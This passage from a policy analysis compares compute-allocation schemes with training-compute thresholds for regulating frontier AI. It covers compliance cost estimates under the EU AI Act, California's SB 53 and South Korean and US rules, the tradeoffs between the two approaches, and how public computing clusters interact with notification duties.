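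The Future Society calls such costs negligible, but that depends on the total they are compared with. Its total includes buying all the chips and other hardware and paying staff for a year. Heim and Koessler count only the computing for the final run, at 2024 prices.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share of total investment (The Future Society) | Computing for the final run (Heim and Koessler) | Compliance as a share of that |
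|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | €1 million | 0.42% | $7 million | 15% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.4 million | 0.07% | $70 million | 2% |

The lower percentage suits a company that builds its own cluster, and the higher one is closer for a start-up that rents computing power. The European Commission estimates that a 10^25 run costs "tens of millions of Euros", which would reduce the share at that level to a few per cent.

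At Heim and Koessler's prices, the start-up's run costs about $21 million and compliance adds around 5%, compared with less than 1% for the large company. If the start-up gets its chips free, compliance could become one of its larger cash expenses after salaries, but the start-up would still be far better off than without the chips.

The memo omits some potentially large costs: protecting the model's parameters from theft and handling incidents after release, both of which the final Act requires, and the cost of delay if evaluations hold up a launch. It also excludes, by design, testing that companies already do.

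American estimates of compliance work are usually in hours. In 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would require companies to report on models above 10^26 operations and on very large clusters, but not to run new safety tests. It expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies and thought the rule covered at most 15 of them, which works out to about 333 hours each for 15 companies. At $148 an hour, a rate for cybersecurity consultants that Rinehart (2025) quotes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, each company would spend about $49,000 a year.

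Three trade groups told BIS that the figure was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Spread over 333 hours, even her lower figure comes to about $1,700 an hour, so she must have had much more work in mind. Official estimates do have a poor record. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

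Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a critic of these laws, asked language models to estimate the hours instead. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he reports that they estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year of compliance with New York's original RAISE bill and 280 to 1,600 hours a year afterwards. At the same consultant's rate, the first year would cost $158,000 to $416,000. The models had no records of companies' actual compliance costs, so their estimates are little better than guesses. The Act that New York adopted is also less demanding than that bill.

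Still, Wan's highest figure is about 0.2% of the large company's $375 million run. Even if every published estimate were several times too low, the direct cost would be small for a company of that size. Compliance may not improve safety, though. *통합적 접근의 명암* (Kim and Omaar, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that South Korea's compute threshold adds paperwork without making companies more accountable.

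### The tradeoffs

| | Allocation scheme | Training-compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, up to tens of millions of dollars for a large run | Developers, perhaps $1 million to $2 million per model, and taxpayers for a small office |
| When the state acts | Before training, when someone applies | Before training in the EU, mostly at or after release in California |
| Who is wrongly caught or missed | Misses anyone with private chips; may fund firms that would have paid | Catches wasteful training; misses efficient training |
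| How fast it can change | With each funding round | In months by decree, longer by legislation |
| Favouritism and lobbying | Officials choose individual winners | Companies lobby over a rule that covers them all |

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Justice Department expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff to enforce SB 53. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill with more duties, so the actual cost may be lower. India's $13 million subsidy for the start-up would cover more than six years of enforcement at the estimated cost. California pays for enforcement out of general revenue, while Illinois charges large developers fees, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

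**When the state acts.** Officials who award chips can ask questions while the answers can still affect whether the run happens. They lose most of that influence once the applicant has used its computing hours. A threshold law covers companies that never apply for an allocation, but the official who receives a notification can't stop the run just by withholding approval. The drawback of acting early is that nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Reviewers might turn down the efficient developer because its plan looks too small to produce anything impressive.

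**Who is wrongly covered or missed.** The start-up and the efficient developer pose the same risk if their models have the same abilities and safeguards. If those abilities are dangerous, California's law fails to cover either developer, and the European presumption fails to cover the efficient one. If they are harmless, the European presumption covers the start-up unnecessarily. *Certified Safe* (2024) forecast that the cost of training a model with threshold-level capabilities would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. The forecast may well be too steep, but even a slower fall would put many more companies in the efficient developer's position.

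**How fast the rule can change.** South Korea's ministry could presumably change a compute figure by amending its AI decree. It published amendments on other matters, such as access for disadvantaged groups and public procurement, on 21 May 2026, to take effect two months later (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). The European Commission would need a delegated act, which would take longer, and California would need a new statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) urged the state to make sure it could replace the metric as well as update the number, but SB 53 provides only for yearly recommendations.

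Quick rule changes can help or hurt the large company. Its run takes three months and its planning much longer, so a decree that changed in two months could impose new duties halfway through. Allocation schemes can change even faster. India's officials can rewrite the terms in the next bidding round, and an applicant has little protection except its contract.

Allocation is open to favouritism and lobbying because an official can make a start-up successful with a single award. Peer review and published criteria help, but they work less well when only two or three applicants can use 21 million GPU-hours.

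Companies can't easily get a fixed compute threshold changed for themselves alone, so they lobby over the wording of the law. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed SB 53, as did the software trade group BSA (2025) in a letter, while three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. Legislators later softened it, but that doesn't prove the lobbying worked, since Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. In South Korea, CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, concentrated on transparency rules, impact assessments and the definition of high-impact AI, which are all more open to argument than a count of operations.

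Europe's designation power is the exception. It is the best way to cover the efficient developer's model, but officials must decide on one named company, which can then lobby them about its own case.

### Where the two policies meet

The European start-up deals with the EU twice, once as a recipient of chips and once as a provider of a systemic-risk model. This will be rare as long as JUPITER is the largest public machine, but a gigafactory could make it routine. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips running all year at 40% utilisation could train 42 models of the start-up's size, or about 126 that just reach 10^25. Even if the operator gave only a tenth of the time to such projects, one gigafactory would add between four and a dozen systemic-risk models a year to the AI Office's work. The EU plans several gigafactories, and their budget should probably be matched by funding for more evaluators.

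The overlap also makes supervision easier. Reaching 10^25 takes about 7 million H100 hours, so an application for 21 million is in effect early notice of a systemic-risk model. EuroHPC could require applicants above 7 million hours to attach their notification to the Commission, and could withhold the last hours until the developer delivers its risk assessment. The start-up has to write both documents anyway. The large company would still deal only with the Commission unless it rented from a gigafactory.

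South Korea could make the same connection inside one ministry. Its AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, from the science ministry and a national committee, lists an "AI highway" of computing infrastructure, the development of national models and regulatory reform among its twelve priorities. The ministry that awards chips to the start-up would also receive safety reports from the start-up if a later model passed 10^26. The ministry could use its records to check the developer's total, but it would be inspecting a model it had paid for.

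California's SB 53 combines a training-compute threshold with a plan for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, but the planning goes ahead only if legislators fund it. The state expected the planning alone to cost $2.5 million, more than the cost of a year of enforcement. If California builds the cluster, a start-up could use state-funded chips for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations and have no duties under the Act's training-compute rules.
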